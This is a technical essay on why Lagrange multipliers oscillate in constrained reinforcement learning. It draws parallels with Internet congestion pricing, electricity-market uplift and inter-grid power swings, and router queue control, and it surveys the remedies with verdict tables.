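The revised metric of July 1987 made a link's cost less sensitive to load. On a typical land line, the cost stayed constant until the link was half full and could not exceed three times the idle cost. Each reported cost averaged the latest measurement with earlier ones and could differ from the previous report by only slightly more than half the idle cost. At 75% load, a link reported twice the normal cost and lost less than 30% of its traffic.

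Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours before and after the change and found that round-trip delay fell by 46% although traffic had risen by 13%. Part of the improvement came from traffic shifting towards nearer destinations, but they attribute most of it to steadier routing. Oscillations could still occur, but they were smaller. The method worked best with many small flows, which could move off a busy link a few at a time. They wrote that with a few large flows, the network would need to split traffic between paths.

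*Cross-Layer Optimization in TCP/IP networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2005) analyzes this mathematically for routing in which each source uses only the path with the lowest total congestion price. With one source and two parallel links of capacity 1, the link in use has a positive price and the idle one a price of zero, so the source switches at every update. The source can send at most 1 unit on a single path, but the optimal value of the dual problem equals the benefit of sending 2 units. The difference in benefit is the duality gap. The paper proves that such a network has an equilibrium exactly when the gap is zero, and that letting sources split their traffic always makes the gap zero. Splitting traffic between paths corresponds to mixing policies in agent training.

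A zero gap does not guarantee stability either. Wang and colleagues analysed a ring of sources that all send to one destination, either clockwise or anticlockwise. With pure congestion prices, all the sources end up reversing direction together at every update unless they start exactly evenly split. Routing can settle if a link's weight is its fixed delay τ plus a times its price. When sources have logarithmic benefits and delays are equal around the ring, each update multiplies the distance from the even split by −a/τ, so the swings die out if a is less than τ.

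When the delays are unequal, routing settles at a split that depends partly on the fixed delays, and total utility falls below its maximum. Increasing a moves the split closer to the best one but makes oscillation more likely. In a simulated network of 30 nodes and 60 flows, routing became unstable at about a = 10. Average utility kept rising for a while as a increased past that point, then fell below what fixed routes would have achieved.

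This remedy depends on having many sources. Their fixed delays differ, so each source switches at a different price and a small price change moves only some of the traffic. A single agent has only one switching point. Giving the careful policy a fixed bonus of 1 would move that point from 0.2 to 0.17, but the cost would still jump from 40 to 10. Limiting how far the price moves at each update also fails, for the same reason a smaller step size does.

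### Megawatts as well as prices

Grid operators face this tie with every plant that makes a flat offer. In the town behind the full line, the LMP and the local plant's offer are both $50. The owner makes no profit at that price, whether the plant produces nothing, 50 MW or 100 MW, but the town needs exactly 50 MW. The owner would do best to shut down if the price were one cent lower and to run at full output if it were one cent higher. The operator therefore sends the price together with an instruction to produce 50 MW, both of which its solver has already computed.

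Start-up costs create a duality gap, which an instruction alone does not settle. Suppose the local plant can produce 100 MW and must spend $1,000 to start up for the hour. At $50 it would lose the whole $1,000. It breaks even only at $60 and full output, where a $10 margin on each of 100 megawatt-hours covers the start-up cost. Below $60 the owner prefers to stay shut, and above $60 the owner prefers to produce 100 MW, so no price makes the 50 MW the town needs the owner's best choice.

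Operators solve this with a side payment called uplift, which covers the costs that the market price does not. Some companies have learned to exploit it. At the $50 LMP, the plant needs $1,000 of uplift. At $60 it would need $500, which is the lowest possible payment, because above $60 the owner would want compensation for not running at full output. That $500 is also the duality gap, the difference between the $5,500 cost of the cheapest plan (including $2,000 for power over the line) and the dual problem's best value of $5,000.

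An operator can issue instructions because it has a model of every plant's costs and limits. The equivalent for an agent is to solve the linear program and take the mixture from the solution, which works only for tasks with few enough states and known transition probabilities. Uplift has no real equivalent, because it compensates an owner who would otherwise refuse the instruction, and a designer can change an agent's training objective directly. The augmented Lagrangian, for example, does this by putting the quantity itself into the objective.

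### Adding curvature

The senders on the shared link could each settle on a rate because their logarithmic benefit is strictly concave (each extra unit is worth less than the one before), so demand fell smoothly as the price rose. If every unit had been worth 0.2, each sender would have sent as much as possible at any price below 0.2 and nothing at any price above it. An agent's return is linear in its occupancy measure, so the designer has to add a strictly concave term to the objective.

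#### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Entropy regularisation adds τ times the entropy to the reward, where τ now stands for the weight of the bonus. Treating the choice between the two policies as a single action, the agent's best probability of being risky becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 30λ)/τ))

This falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as λ rises, and passes through one half at λ = 0.2. With τ = 2 and a step size of 0.01, dual ascent produces 38.6 contacts, then 31.7, 24.7 and 25.0. With τ = 1, the response is still too steep for that step size, and the contacts eventually alternate between about 33 and 17.

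The bonus also makes the agent more likely to choose bad policies. Suppose a third policy makes 25 contacts and returns nothing. At λ = 0.2, the agent would choose it 1.5% of the time with τ = 2 and 11% of the time with τ = 5. At τ = 5, the average return would drop from 7 to 6.2.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) build their method on this idea in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. With entropy in the objective, each multiplier has a unique best policy, so D has a well-defined slope everywhere. Their simplest version trains the policy almost to its optimum before each change in the multiplier. A more practical version starts carefully, then makes only one policy update before each change. In a problem with two actions, ordinary alternating updates oscillated, while the new method converged to the best return with no violation.

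#### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian is an older idea from constrained optimisation. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation, with a weight β. For average cost C and limit d, the agent maximises

return − [max(0, λ + β(C − d))² − λ²] / (2β)

and the multiplier then becomes max(0, λ + β(C − d)). With β = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the two-policy agent makes 40 contacts, then 30, then 25, and stays there. The effective price is λ + β(C − d), so it rises as the agent becomes riskier and falls as it becomes more careful, and the even mixture is now strictly better than either policy. In the spring equation the penalty supplies the missing friction, much as the proportional term of a PID controller does. Unlike the entropy bonus, it does not pull the final policy away from the optimum, because the extra charge is zero once the cost is at the limit.

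The penalty has to apply to the average cost. If it applied to each episode separately, the coin-tossing agent would be penalized in half its episodes. The price therefore depends on the current policy's average, and the reward changes as the policy learns. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, had to adapt the usual convergence proofs for this reason.

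#### What the guarantees are worth

Both papers bound how many policy-gradient evaluations it takes to bring the final policy's lost return and its violation below an error ε. The comparison that follows omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Growth of the bound | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised method of Müller and colleagues (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | × 1,024 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | × 64 |
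| Entropy, one policy update per multiplier update | 1/ε³·⁵ | × 11 |
| Entropy, policy almost fully trained each time | 1/ε² | × 4 |

These bounds are upper limits on the work required, and actual runs may need far less. They cover only tables of action probabilities or simple policies built on fixed features, not deep networks. In the table case, the bound for the augmented Lagrangian also assumes that an episode can begin in any state, which is false for a robot that always starts from its charging dock. The entropy bounds do not need this assumption.

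The augmented Lagrangian paper's experiments are more informative about practice. Lu and colleagues tuned every method by grid search on a small task, Constrained Cliff World. The augmented Lagrangian and two regularised methods approached the best return the constraint allowed without noticeable oscillation, while the 2024 method of Müller and colleagues failed to reach the optimal policy. When the policy used 60 features instead of a full table, the augmented Lagrangian still converged, but a regularised method with comparable guarantees did poorly. PPO with plain dual ascent did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian.

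The same happened on the simulated robots of Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, where the new method performed about as well as PPO with plain dual ascent. Robot policies trained with PPO already randomise their actions and change slowly, which may provide some of the missing curvature. These tasks may also have enough intermediate policies for an ordinary price to work.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried optimistic updates, a remedy that adds no curvature. These replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, an estimate of the next gradient, which makes the iterates spiral inwards. They report that this converged on small problems and improved strong baselines on robot control. They also proved that using it for only the multiplier, or only the policy, does not converge on some problems. In the later comparison by Lu and colleagues, the method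 oscillated rapidly on the cliff task before converging, and it performed poorly with the 60 features.

### Multipliers that vary with time or place

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the cycling. They add the multipliers to the agent's observations and train it to act well for every value they might take. After training, dual ascent keeps updating the multipliers while the agent works. When the patrolling agent has neglected an outpost, that outpost's multiplier rises until the agent goes there. The agent already has a policy for the new multiplier, so it switches at once. With ordinary training, the multiplier crossed the switching point at about episode 382,000, but the policy did not change until about episode 390,000.

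They proved that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and that the loss of reward shrinks with the step size. They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs met the requirements. The method suits patrols, energy budgets and other limits on totals over time. For hazard contacts, it would mean deploying an agent that alternates by design between 40 contacts and 10. The agent also needs a reliable measurement of its cost for as long as it operates.

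In a related approach, the agent's state includes the constraint cost accumulated so far. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation (2026)* contrasts its version with a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, which sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance runs out in order to rule out violations almost entirely. The newer method uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violation.

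Other designers want a limit to hold in every state. For this case, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a uniform price makes an agent too cautious in safe places and leaves it unsafe near hazards. They use a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state, much as a power grid has a separate locational marginal price (LMP) at each point.

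Networks that set a multiplier for each state oscillate even more than a single multiplier. An update for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states, so the network can set them too high in safe states near a hazard, or let them fall at a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. Zhang and colleagues add the squared penalty and train the network towards the target max(0, λ + βF), where F is the violation expected from that state. They update the network only once every 200 policy steps.

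The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. Dual ascent oscillated badly with both a single multiplier and a multiplier network. An earlier augmented Lagrangian method and PID control reduced the swings but often lowered reward. The new method was steadier and had the best overall balance of return and cost. Oscillation increased when the multiplier network was trained by ordinary gradient ascent with the squared penalty still in place, so the penalty alone does not explain the result.

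Their convergence proof provides weaker support than these experiments because it assumes that return is concave and violation is convex in the policy. This assumption excludes agents like the one with only a risky and a careful policy.

### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utilities | Supported only by argument | Return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the evidence concerns an added entropy term instead |
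| Fixed component in the price | Not transferable | It spreads out the switching points of many sources, and one agent has only one |
| Bounds on link cost and its movement | Not transferable to this fault | The two-policy agent alternates however slowly the price moves |
| Dispatch instructions | Not transferable to large tasks | They require a model of how the agent responds |
| Uplift | Not transferable | An agent in training has no outside profit to replace |
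| Entropy regularisation | Tested in agents | It converged on small tasks, at some cost in reward |
| Optimistic updates | Tested in agents | Results were good in the original paper and mixed in a later comparison |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Tested in agents | It was steady on small tasks and about level with plain dual ascent on simulated robots |
| Multipliers in the agent's state | Tested in agents | It met long-run limits in a patrol simulation, but single episodes may exceed them |
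| Separate multipliers for each state | Tested in agents | They worked on eight simulated robot tasks when combined with a squared penalty and target-based training |

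## Setting the step size against the delay

Dual ascent can keep missing the right price, even when one exists, if each update moves the multiplier too far. Whether an update is too large depends on the loop gain, which is the step size times the change in constraint cost caused by a unit change in the multiplier. The example agent makes 40 fewer contacts for each unit added to λ, so a step size of 0.01 gives a loop gain of 0.4. If the whole effect appeared before the next update, each update would remove 40% of the excess.

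Loop gain also explains the effect of reward scale in the PointGoal1 runs. Multiplying the rewards by ten would cut the example agent's response to a unit of λ from 40 contacts to 4, so a step size of 0.1 would give the same loop gain as a step size of 0.01 with the original rewards (0.1 × 4 = 0.01 × 40).

### How much delay a price can tolerate

Suppose that the multiplier moves continuously and that each change takes a time T to affect the measured cost. Let e be the excess over the limit and K the loop gain per unit of time. Then

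e′(t) = −K × e(t − T)

because the cost is now responding to the price change that the excess caused a time T ago.

A smooth decline would have the form e^(−zt/T), where a larger z means a faster decline. Substituting this into the equation gives

z × e^(−z) = K × T

The left side is largest at z = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. A smooth decline is therefore possible only if K × T is at most 1/e. Above that value the excess overshoots and oscillates, but the swings still die out if K × T is only slightly larger.

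The oscillations stop dying out when K × T reaches π/2, or about 1.57. A steady wave, cos(ωt), then satisfies the equation, with ω = K and a delay of a quarter of a cycle. The price already runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The delay adds another quarter, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the cost further in the direction it is already going. At this boundary, a cycle lasts about four delays, so a quarter of the cycle length on a cost curve gives a rough estimate of the delay.

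A delay is more dangerous than the gradual response of the agent that closed a tenth of its gap at each update. That agent began to respond at once, and in the spring equation its swings always shrink, however large the step size. But its condition for avoiding overshoot is similar: K times the response time must be at most 1/4, where the response time is the inverse of the share of the gap closed per update (ten updates in that case).

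### The same limits in updates

Training moves the multiplier in steps. If G is the loop gain per update and the cost responds n updates late, the excess follows

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − G × eₖ₋ₙ

The same two arguments give the discrete bounds. A smooth decline zᵏ requires zⁿ(1 − z) = G, and the left side is never larger than nⁿ/(n + 1)ⁿ⁺¹. A steady wave appears when G = 2 sin(π/(4n + 2)). Dividing both bounds by 40 gives the step sizes for the example agent:

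| Delay in updates | Largest step size without overshoot | Step size at which swings stop shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0063 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0037 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |

For delays of one update or more, both columns are close to the continuous formulas with T = n + ½. The extra ½ is there because the multiplier stays constant between updates.

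The step size of 0.01 that worked well without delay is too large for a delay of five updates. The multiplier climbs to 2.72, falls back to zero, and repeats this cycle about every 23 updates. The number of contacts swings between 0 and 65.

With the step size at the no-overshoot bound, contacts decline smoothly to the limit of 25, but the summed positive violation reaches about 600 on the way. Raising the step size by half, to 0.0025, lets contacts dip three below the limit and reduces the summed violation to about 430. A designer who cares about violations during training should therefore accept a little overshoot.

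Changing the multiplier only once every six batches can work better still, because each measurement then includes the full effect of the last change. A step size of 0.025 brings the agent to its limit in one move, with a summed violation of 240, the least that any rule starting from λ = 0 could achieve with this delay. Choosing that step size requires knowing exactly how the agent responds to the multiplier. If the agent were twice as sensitive, the same step size would make it alternate forever between exceeding its limit and falling below it. Halving the step size leaves a margin for that error. At the original sensitivity, it gives a summed violation of 480, still below the 600 from small steps at every batch.

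### Rules that senders and links can apply alone

On the Internet the delay is the round-trip time, which differs between senders on the same link. Nobody knows all the delays, so nobody can compute one safe step size for the whole network. Johari and Tan (2001), in *End-to-end congestion control for the Internet*, worked out exactly when one sender on one link is stable. For larger networks they looked for a condition that each computer could apply knowing only its own round-trip time. They found one for senders with equal round-trip times, and simulations suggested that it also held for unequal ones. Later work proved that it does, as *Design Considerations Based on Stability for a Class of TCP Algorithms* (2025) recounts.

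Glenn Vinnicombe's version of the rule applies to links that compute a price from their current load and senders that adjust their rates gradually. *Global Stability of Internet Congestion Controllers with Heterogeneous Delays* (Ying, Dullerud and Srikant, 2004) states it as κ × T × h ≤ π/2 for each sender, where κ is how fast the sender adjusts, T is its round-trip time, and h is how steeply link prices rise with load. A sender with twice the round-trip time has to adjust half as fast.

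Paganini, Wang and colleagues (2003), in *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks*, found a similar rule for links that accumulate their price, as dual ascent does. The loop gain grows with the number of senders, and neither the links nor the senders have that number. They solved this problem by using the fact that the rates on a full link add up to its capacity at equilibrium. Each link divides its step size by its capacity, and each sender makes its response to the price proportional to its current rate divided by its round-trip time.

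Two senders share the example link of capacity 10, each sending 5 units per second. One has a round trip of 20 milliseconds and the other 200. If α is the common gain setting, the first sender changes its rate by 5α/0.02 per unit of price and the second by 5α/0.2. Multiplying each response by the link's 1/10 and the sender's own delay gives a contribution of α/2 per sender. The contributions add up to α however many senders share the link, and the loop is stable if α is below π/2. When a path crosses several full links, the sender also divides its response by an upper bound on the number of those links. Paganini and colleagues proved that these rules keep any network stable near its equilibrium, whatever its delays and capacities, provided that no full link's traffic duplicates that of others.

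Using a response proportional to the current rate to keep the system stable fixes the shape of each sender's demand curve, so a sender can no longer choose, for example, the logarithmic benefit used earlier. A second version of the scheme restores this choice by letting senders move towards their preferred rates more slowly than the price loop works, but it requires a known upper bound on round-trip times.

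These conditions can be stricter than necessary. Ying and colleagues showed that when h is below a threshold set by the sender's adjustment rule, the network converges from any starting point at every κ. They simulated a network with four routes and five links that met this condition. It converged slowly at a κ of 0.1, worked well at 1, and oscillated widely at 5 before reaching equilibrium. Zhang, Kang and Loguinov (2007) also proved in *Delay-Independent Stability and Performance of Distributed Congestion Control* that a class of single-link controllers is stable under arbitrary delays.

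In Ying and colleagues' case, the loop passes on no more than the error it receives, so late corrections cannot build up. Plain dual ascent keeps a running total of the error, which grows for as long as the error lasts, and a long enough delay will destabilise it at any step size above zero.

For an agent with one constraint, the rule that carries over is to divide the step size by the delay. With several constraints, the gains can also add up. For example, if three kinds of cost all fall when a robot slows down, raising any of the three multipliers reduces all three costs. Dividing each step size by the number of constraints at their limits would follow the networks' rule for paths with several full links.

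### Passing wholesale prices to consumers

An electricity price can oscillate even if the operator recalculates it from scratch every time. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2012) models a scheme in which households and firms pay the wholesale price as it changes, without telling the operator in advance how they would respond to each price. The operator predicts demand for the next period, in the simplest case by assuming it will equal the last period's, and announces the marginal cost of supplying that amount as the price. Consumers adjust their demand to that price, and the new demand becomes the next prediction. High demand therefore leads to a high price, which leads to low demand and then a low price.

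Whether these swings shrink depends on the price elasticities of demand and supply, which are the percentage changes in consumption and production for a 1% change in price. Suppose a 1% price rise makes producers supply 1% more and consumers use 0.5% less. If the price starts 10% too high, demand falls by about 5%, so the next price is about 5% too low, and the one after that 2.5% too high. If consumers instead use 1.5% less for each 1% price rise, the errors grow from 10% to 15% and then to 22.5%.

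Roozbehani and colleagues define the maximal relative price elasticity as the largest ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity over all prices. The market is stable if this ratio is below one and may be unstable if it is above one. In one of their examples, the ratio reaches 2 under the standard definition of elasticity, but the market still settles if enough of the demand doesn't respond to price. They widen the definition to cover such cases.

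A stable market can still be volatile. When demand also varies at random, their bound on the average change in supply between periods is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the ratio. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound five times as large. Equipment that lets consumers react more readily to prices increases θ, even though it is meant to help balance the grid.

Better forecasts helped only to a limited extent. In simulations, predictions built from a weighted sum of past demand could not make the market settle from every starting point once θ exceeded 1.05. When the market started close to equilibrium, they worked up to a θ of about 3. The model ignores line and generator limits, and the paper does not test it on a market where consumers paid such prices.

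Moving the price only part of the way to the newly calculated one would reduce the gain directly. With a ratio of 1.5, moving it halfway multiplies the error by about −0.25 each time instead of −1.5. But the price would then differ from the marginal cost of the power being sold. A smaller step size in training doesn't have this problem, because the multiplier does not have to equal anyone's current cost.

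### Power swings between neighbouring grids

Neighbouring grid operators run a price loop with a known delay. A transmission line in one operator's area often carries power from plants in the next. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the central United States, shares such lines with the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and with PJM Interconnection to its east. When a shared line reaches its limit, the operator responsible for it sends the neighbour the line's shadow price and asks it to cut the flow by some number of megawatts. The neighbour adjusts its plants to make the cut if it can do so at or below that price. They repeat the exchange every five minutes.

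Potomac Economics' *OMS-RSC Seams Study* (2020), by the company that monitors MISO's market, explains how this produces "power swings". The neighbour provides so much relief that the line is no longer full, so its shadow price drops to zero by complementary slackness. The neighbour then receives a price of zero and withdraws the relief. The line fills again, the shadow price spikes, and the cycle repeats.

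Potomac Economics looked for such cycles between June 2018 and May 2019. It counted an interval as oscillating if the shadow price went from above $100 to zero and back above $100 within three intervals, or if the line stopped being full within ten minutes of a violation. On SPP's lines, 4.9% of the coordinated intervals oscillated, compared with 0.5% on MISO's. The worst cases were lines where the responsible operator had almost no plants of its own that could help. Cycles were also common where the neighbouring operator had plenty of fast, cheap relief, as on SPP lines affected by MISO's wind farms. In both situations a small change in price moves a lot of power, so the loop gain is high.

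The way operators calculated the requests made matters worse. Each request was the sum of the current overload, the relief already provided, and a discretionary amount, usually 5% or 10% of the line's limit but sometimes as much as 20%. The discretionary amount applied only while the line was within its limit. During a violation the overload replaced it, and the overload averaged 3%, so the request could shrink just as the line went over its limit.

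According to Potomac Economics, ideal requests would have reduced the value of congestion by about $41 million over the year, but the five-minute lag made about $10 million of this reduction unachievable. Achieving the other $32 million or so would have saved almost $4 million in actual production costs.

Ren, Xavier and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Market-to-Market Coordination*, reproduced a power swing in a simulated grid. When the neighbour's relief left the line with spare capacity, the price dropped to zero and the neighbour's flow jumped from 109 MW to 188 MW. The simulation had none of the extra delays of real operations, so the swing came from the two operators calculating in turn and from a price that could fall to zero in one step. Ren and colleagues expect the swings to be worse in practice, because the operators calculate their dispatch at different times and plants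 take time to follow instructions.

Operators and researchers have tried several remedies:

- MISO and SPP can switch on software that holds the neighbour's price at an average of recent shadow prices. Potomac Economics considered this an improvement but not a long-term solution.
- Chen, Jiang and Mallinger proposed an adaptive relief request in 2017 to steady the change in flow from one dispatch to the next. Ren and colleagues say that it partly reduced the oscillation.
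- Potomac Economics recommended an automatic limit on how fast shadow prices and relief can fall. In the longer term it wants operators to exchange the cost and quantity of available relief. If a neighbour provided 8 MW at $50 on a 100 MW line, the responsible operator would then give up that relief only if it could replace it for less than $50.
- Ren and colleagues tested the alternating direction method of multipliers, a relative of the augmented Lagrangian that splits a problem between two solvers. It reached the lowest achievable cost in all 13 test cases, whereas the existing process did so in three. It needed between 6 and 253 rounds of exchange, all before any power flowed.

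Such changes can take years. In *MISO-PJM JOA Biennial Review*, a joint report from February 2026, MISO and PJM wrote that they had still not introduced the measures recommended in 2020 against power swings on their shared border. They described the effect there as minimal compared with the border between MISO and SPP, gave the work low priority, and hoped to take it up in 2026. MISO and SPP had made similar changes in January 2018, so the remedy was already available when the oscillations that Potomac Economics counted occurred.

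### Where the delay comes from in training

Long episodes add delay that is easy to overlook. In the Safety Gym runs, with 1,000-step episodes and an update every 128 steps, an episode that ended in the current batch had begun almost eight updates earlier. If its contacts were spread evenly, the average one happened about four updates before it affected the multiplier. Averaging the cost over the last five batches to reduce noise would add another two updates.

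Off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience, have a different source of delay. *SGPC* (2026) explains that they update the multiplier using a cost critic, a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. The critic evaluates the current policy's actions, but in states drawn from the stored experience, many of which come from older policies. The critic also takes time to learn the costs of a changed policy, and until it does, the multiplier responds to costs the agent no longer incurs.

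The policy is often the slowest part, because its learning rate limits how much one batch can change its behaviour. These delays add up, which is a reason to keep the step size small. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the multiplier reacts too slowly, the policy violates the limit in the meantime.

### Two timescales

Many convergence proofs avoid the delay by separating two timescales. The policy's learning rate and the multiplier's step size both shrink during training, but the multiplier's shrinks faster, so the ratio of its step size to the policy's learning rate goes to zero. Eventually the multiplier is nearly constant while the policy adapts, so each multiplier update responds to a policy that has effectively finished adapting. Any fixed delay becomes harmless because the multiplier hardly moves during it.

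Such proofs often describe only the limit of an infinitely long run. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) cites Vivek Borkar's 2005 algorithm for constrained decision processes as having an asymptotic guarantee.

A slow multiplier lets more violations accumulate early in a finite run. Suppose the example agent adapts fully to every multiplier, and the step size at update k is 0.01/k, a schedule that such proofs commonly allow. The agent needs almost 380 updates to come within 2.5 contacts of its limit, compared with 6 at a constant step size of 0.01. By then its summed violation is about 1,600 instead of 100. Starting λ near its expected final value avoids much of this early violation, if an earlier run or a simulator provides an estimate.

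Chen and colleagues give a bound that shows the same trade-off for a constant step size η. After N updates, the best multiplier found so far falls short of the optimum of the dual problem by at most

(starting error)²/(2ηN) + η × (largest violation)²/2 + average policy error

The first term is large when η is small, because the multiplier has not had time to reach the right value, and the second grows with η because the multiplier keeps overshooting. The sum of these two terms is smallest when η equals the starting error divided by the product of the largest violation and the square root of N. For the example agent, with a starting error of 1, a largest violation of 40 and 1,000 updates, that is 0.0008. This is far below the 0.025 that the agent could handle if there were no delay, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

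In practice, designers often keep the step size constant and make several policy updates for each change in the multiplier. This is the waiting strategy from the delay example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used it on simulated robots, updating their multiplier network once every 200 policy steps.

### Learning rates that depend on the multiplier

Raising λ also makes the policy's gradients larger, because the cost term carries more weight. In one test with a simulated car, Chen and colleagues held λ fixed and compared two policy learning rates. At λ = 1 the better rate was 0.0006, and at λ = 5 it was 0.0003. They therefore propose two rules for reducing the policy's learning rate as λ rises. One divides a constant by the sum of λ and another constant, and the other divides by the square of such a sum.

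They tested these rules on four simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10, using the same constants throughout. With PPO, the rules beat every fixed learning rate on two tasks and roughly matched the best one on the other two. On the car task, they also scaled the learning rates between 0.2 and 4 times the original setting. The standard deviation of average return across these settings was about 15 under the adaptive rules and 41 with fixed rates. Average return was 529 and 531 under the two rules, compared with 514 with fixed rates. But average cost also rose, from 9.0 with fixed rates to 11.0 under one rule, which is over the limit, and 9.9 under the other.

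The experiments used a PID multiplier, so they do not show how much the rules would help plain dual ascent. The derivation also assumes a bowl-shaped Lagrangian, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning generally does not produce one.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) deals with large gradients by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. This shrinks the steps towards the best policy without changing which policy is best. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust for the size of gradients, largely cancel this rescaling, but a lower learning rate still has its full effect.

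Both remedies can slow the policy's response when the multiplier is high. With the published constants, the first rule's learning rate at λ = 5 is about three-eighths of its rate at λ = 0. If the policy takes correspondingly longer to respond, the multiplier's safe step size shrinks too. A designer who adds an adaptive learning rate should therefore measure the delay again at a high multiplier.

### Measuring the loop gain

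A small experiment can provide the numbers for the delay conditions. The designer pauses the multiplier updates, saves the policy and trains two copies of it, one with the old λ and one with a slightly higher λ. Comparing the copies separates the effect of λ from changes that would have happened anyway, such as an increase in contacts because the robot is still learning to run. Raising λ rather than lowering it mostly reduces reward instead of safety during the test.

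The agent's response is the difference in cost, once it has stopped growing, divided by the change in λ. For the example agent, raising λ from 1 to 1.2 should reduce contacts from 25 to 17. If contacts vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 25, this difference of 8 has a standard error of 1.8 with 400 test episodes for each copy. The estimated response is then 40, with a standard error of 9. Planning for a response of 58, two standard errors higher, is safer and lowers the no-overshoot step size at a delay of five updates from 0.0017 to about 0.0012.

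The same curves show the delay, which is the number of updates before the costs begin to separate, and the response time, which is roughly how many more updates they take to cover two-thirds of the final difference. The measurement should use the same episode totals, smoothing or critic as the multiplier update, because these add delay. Keeping the loop gain times the sum of the delay and response time below 1/4 avoids overshoot, whether the response is late, gradual or both. With a delay of 5, a response time of 10 and a response of 40, the step size should be at most about 0.0004.

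A measurement made at one multiplier applies only near that multiplier. Spoor and colleagues' curves from fixed multipliers had very different slopes at different points. The step size therefore has to suit the steepest part of the curve that training is likely to cross.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly follows this approach. It tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment and finds the largest at which the agent still earns more than 75% of its unconstrained return. It uses that value, which is between 1 and 30 depending on the environment, as both the multiplier's upper bound and its step size, with violations scaled by the largest budget in use. On average, the multiplier then peaked at between a quarter and a half of its upper bound. The rule adapts the step size to each task, but it relies on how reward responds to λ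 and does not measure how cost responds or how long that response is delayed.

### Verdicts

| Remedy | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step size set from measured response and delay | Supported only by argument | The closest test used the response of reward and ignored delay |
| Step size divided by the number of constraints at their limits | Supported only by argument | The proof covers network links and senders |
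| Scaling by link capacity and sender rates | Not transferable | It relies on many senders whose rates add up to a known capacity |
| Announced demand or relief curves | Not transferable | A policy cannot report in advance how it would respond to another price |
| Holding the price at a recent average | Supported only by argument | It reduced power swings, but averaging adds delay |
| Alternating direction method of multipliers | Not transferable | It needs many rounds before anyone acts, and each round of training can cause violations |
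| Several policy updates per multiplier update | Tested in agents | It worked on simulated robots as part of a larger method |
| Step sizes that shrink on two timescales | Supported only by argument | The proofs describe endless runs, and early violations can be large |
| Policy learning rate that falls as λ rises | Tested in agents | It made tuning easier on simulated tasks with a PID multiplier |
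| Objective divided by 1 + λ | Tested in agents | The tests covered it only together with a new multiplier rule |

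## Damping the multiplier

A small step size keeps the price loop stable, but violations accumulate while the multiplier rises. Engineers who designed router queues faced the same trade-off in the 1990s. They made the price depend on whether congestion was growing or shrinking, as well as on how much had built up. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues applied the same kind of control to safe reinforcement learning.

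### Controlling a router's queue

A simple router drops packets only when its buffer is full. By then every packet waits behind a long queue, and many senders lose packets and slow down at the same time. In 1993 Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson proposed Random Early Detection (RED), which drops or marks a few packets before the buffer fills. The router keeps a moving average of its queue length and drops nothing while the average is below a minimum threshold. Between the minimum and a maximum threshold, the drop probability rises linearly with the average. Above the maximum, the router drops every arriving packet.

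Suppose the line runs from zero at 50 packets to 10% at 150. With an average queue of 60 packets, the router drops 1% of packets. TCP's sending rate varies roughly with the inverse square root of the loss rate, so if the number of senders doubles, each must send at half the rate, which requires four times the loss rate. The router reaches 4% only when the average queue has grown to 90 packets, since a higher price under RED always requires a longer queue.

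The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets Internet standards, recommended RED in 1998, but operators found it hard to tune. Christiansen and colleagues tested it on web traffic in 2000. Up to about 90% load, RED barely changed response times. Above that, careful tuning helped somewhat, but the results were very sensitive to the settings. In 2015, the IETF stopped recommending RED specifically.

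Hollot, Misra, Towsley and Gong explained the difficulty in 2001 with a model of the whole feedback loop. Near equilibrium, a small change in drop probability eventually changes the queue length by R³C³/(4N²) packets per unit of probability, where R is the round-trip time, C is the link's capacity in packets per second and N is the number of senders. The queue becomes eight times as sensitive if the round-trip time doubles and four times as sensitive if the number of senders halves. Settings that work at busy hours can therefore make the queue oscillate when there are fewer senders.

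Their proportional-integral (PI) controller compares the queue q with a target and updates the drop probability p at fixed intervals:

new p = p + a × (q − target) − b × (previous q − target)

With a slightly larger than b, this can be rewritten as

new p = p + (a − b) × (q − target) + b × (q − previous q)

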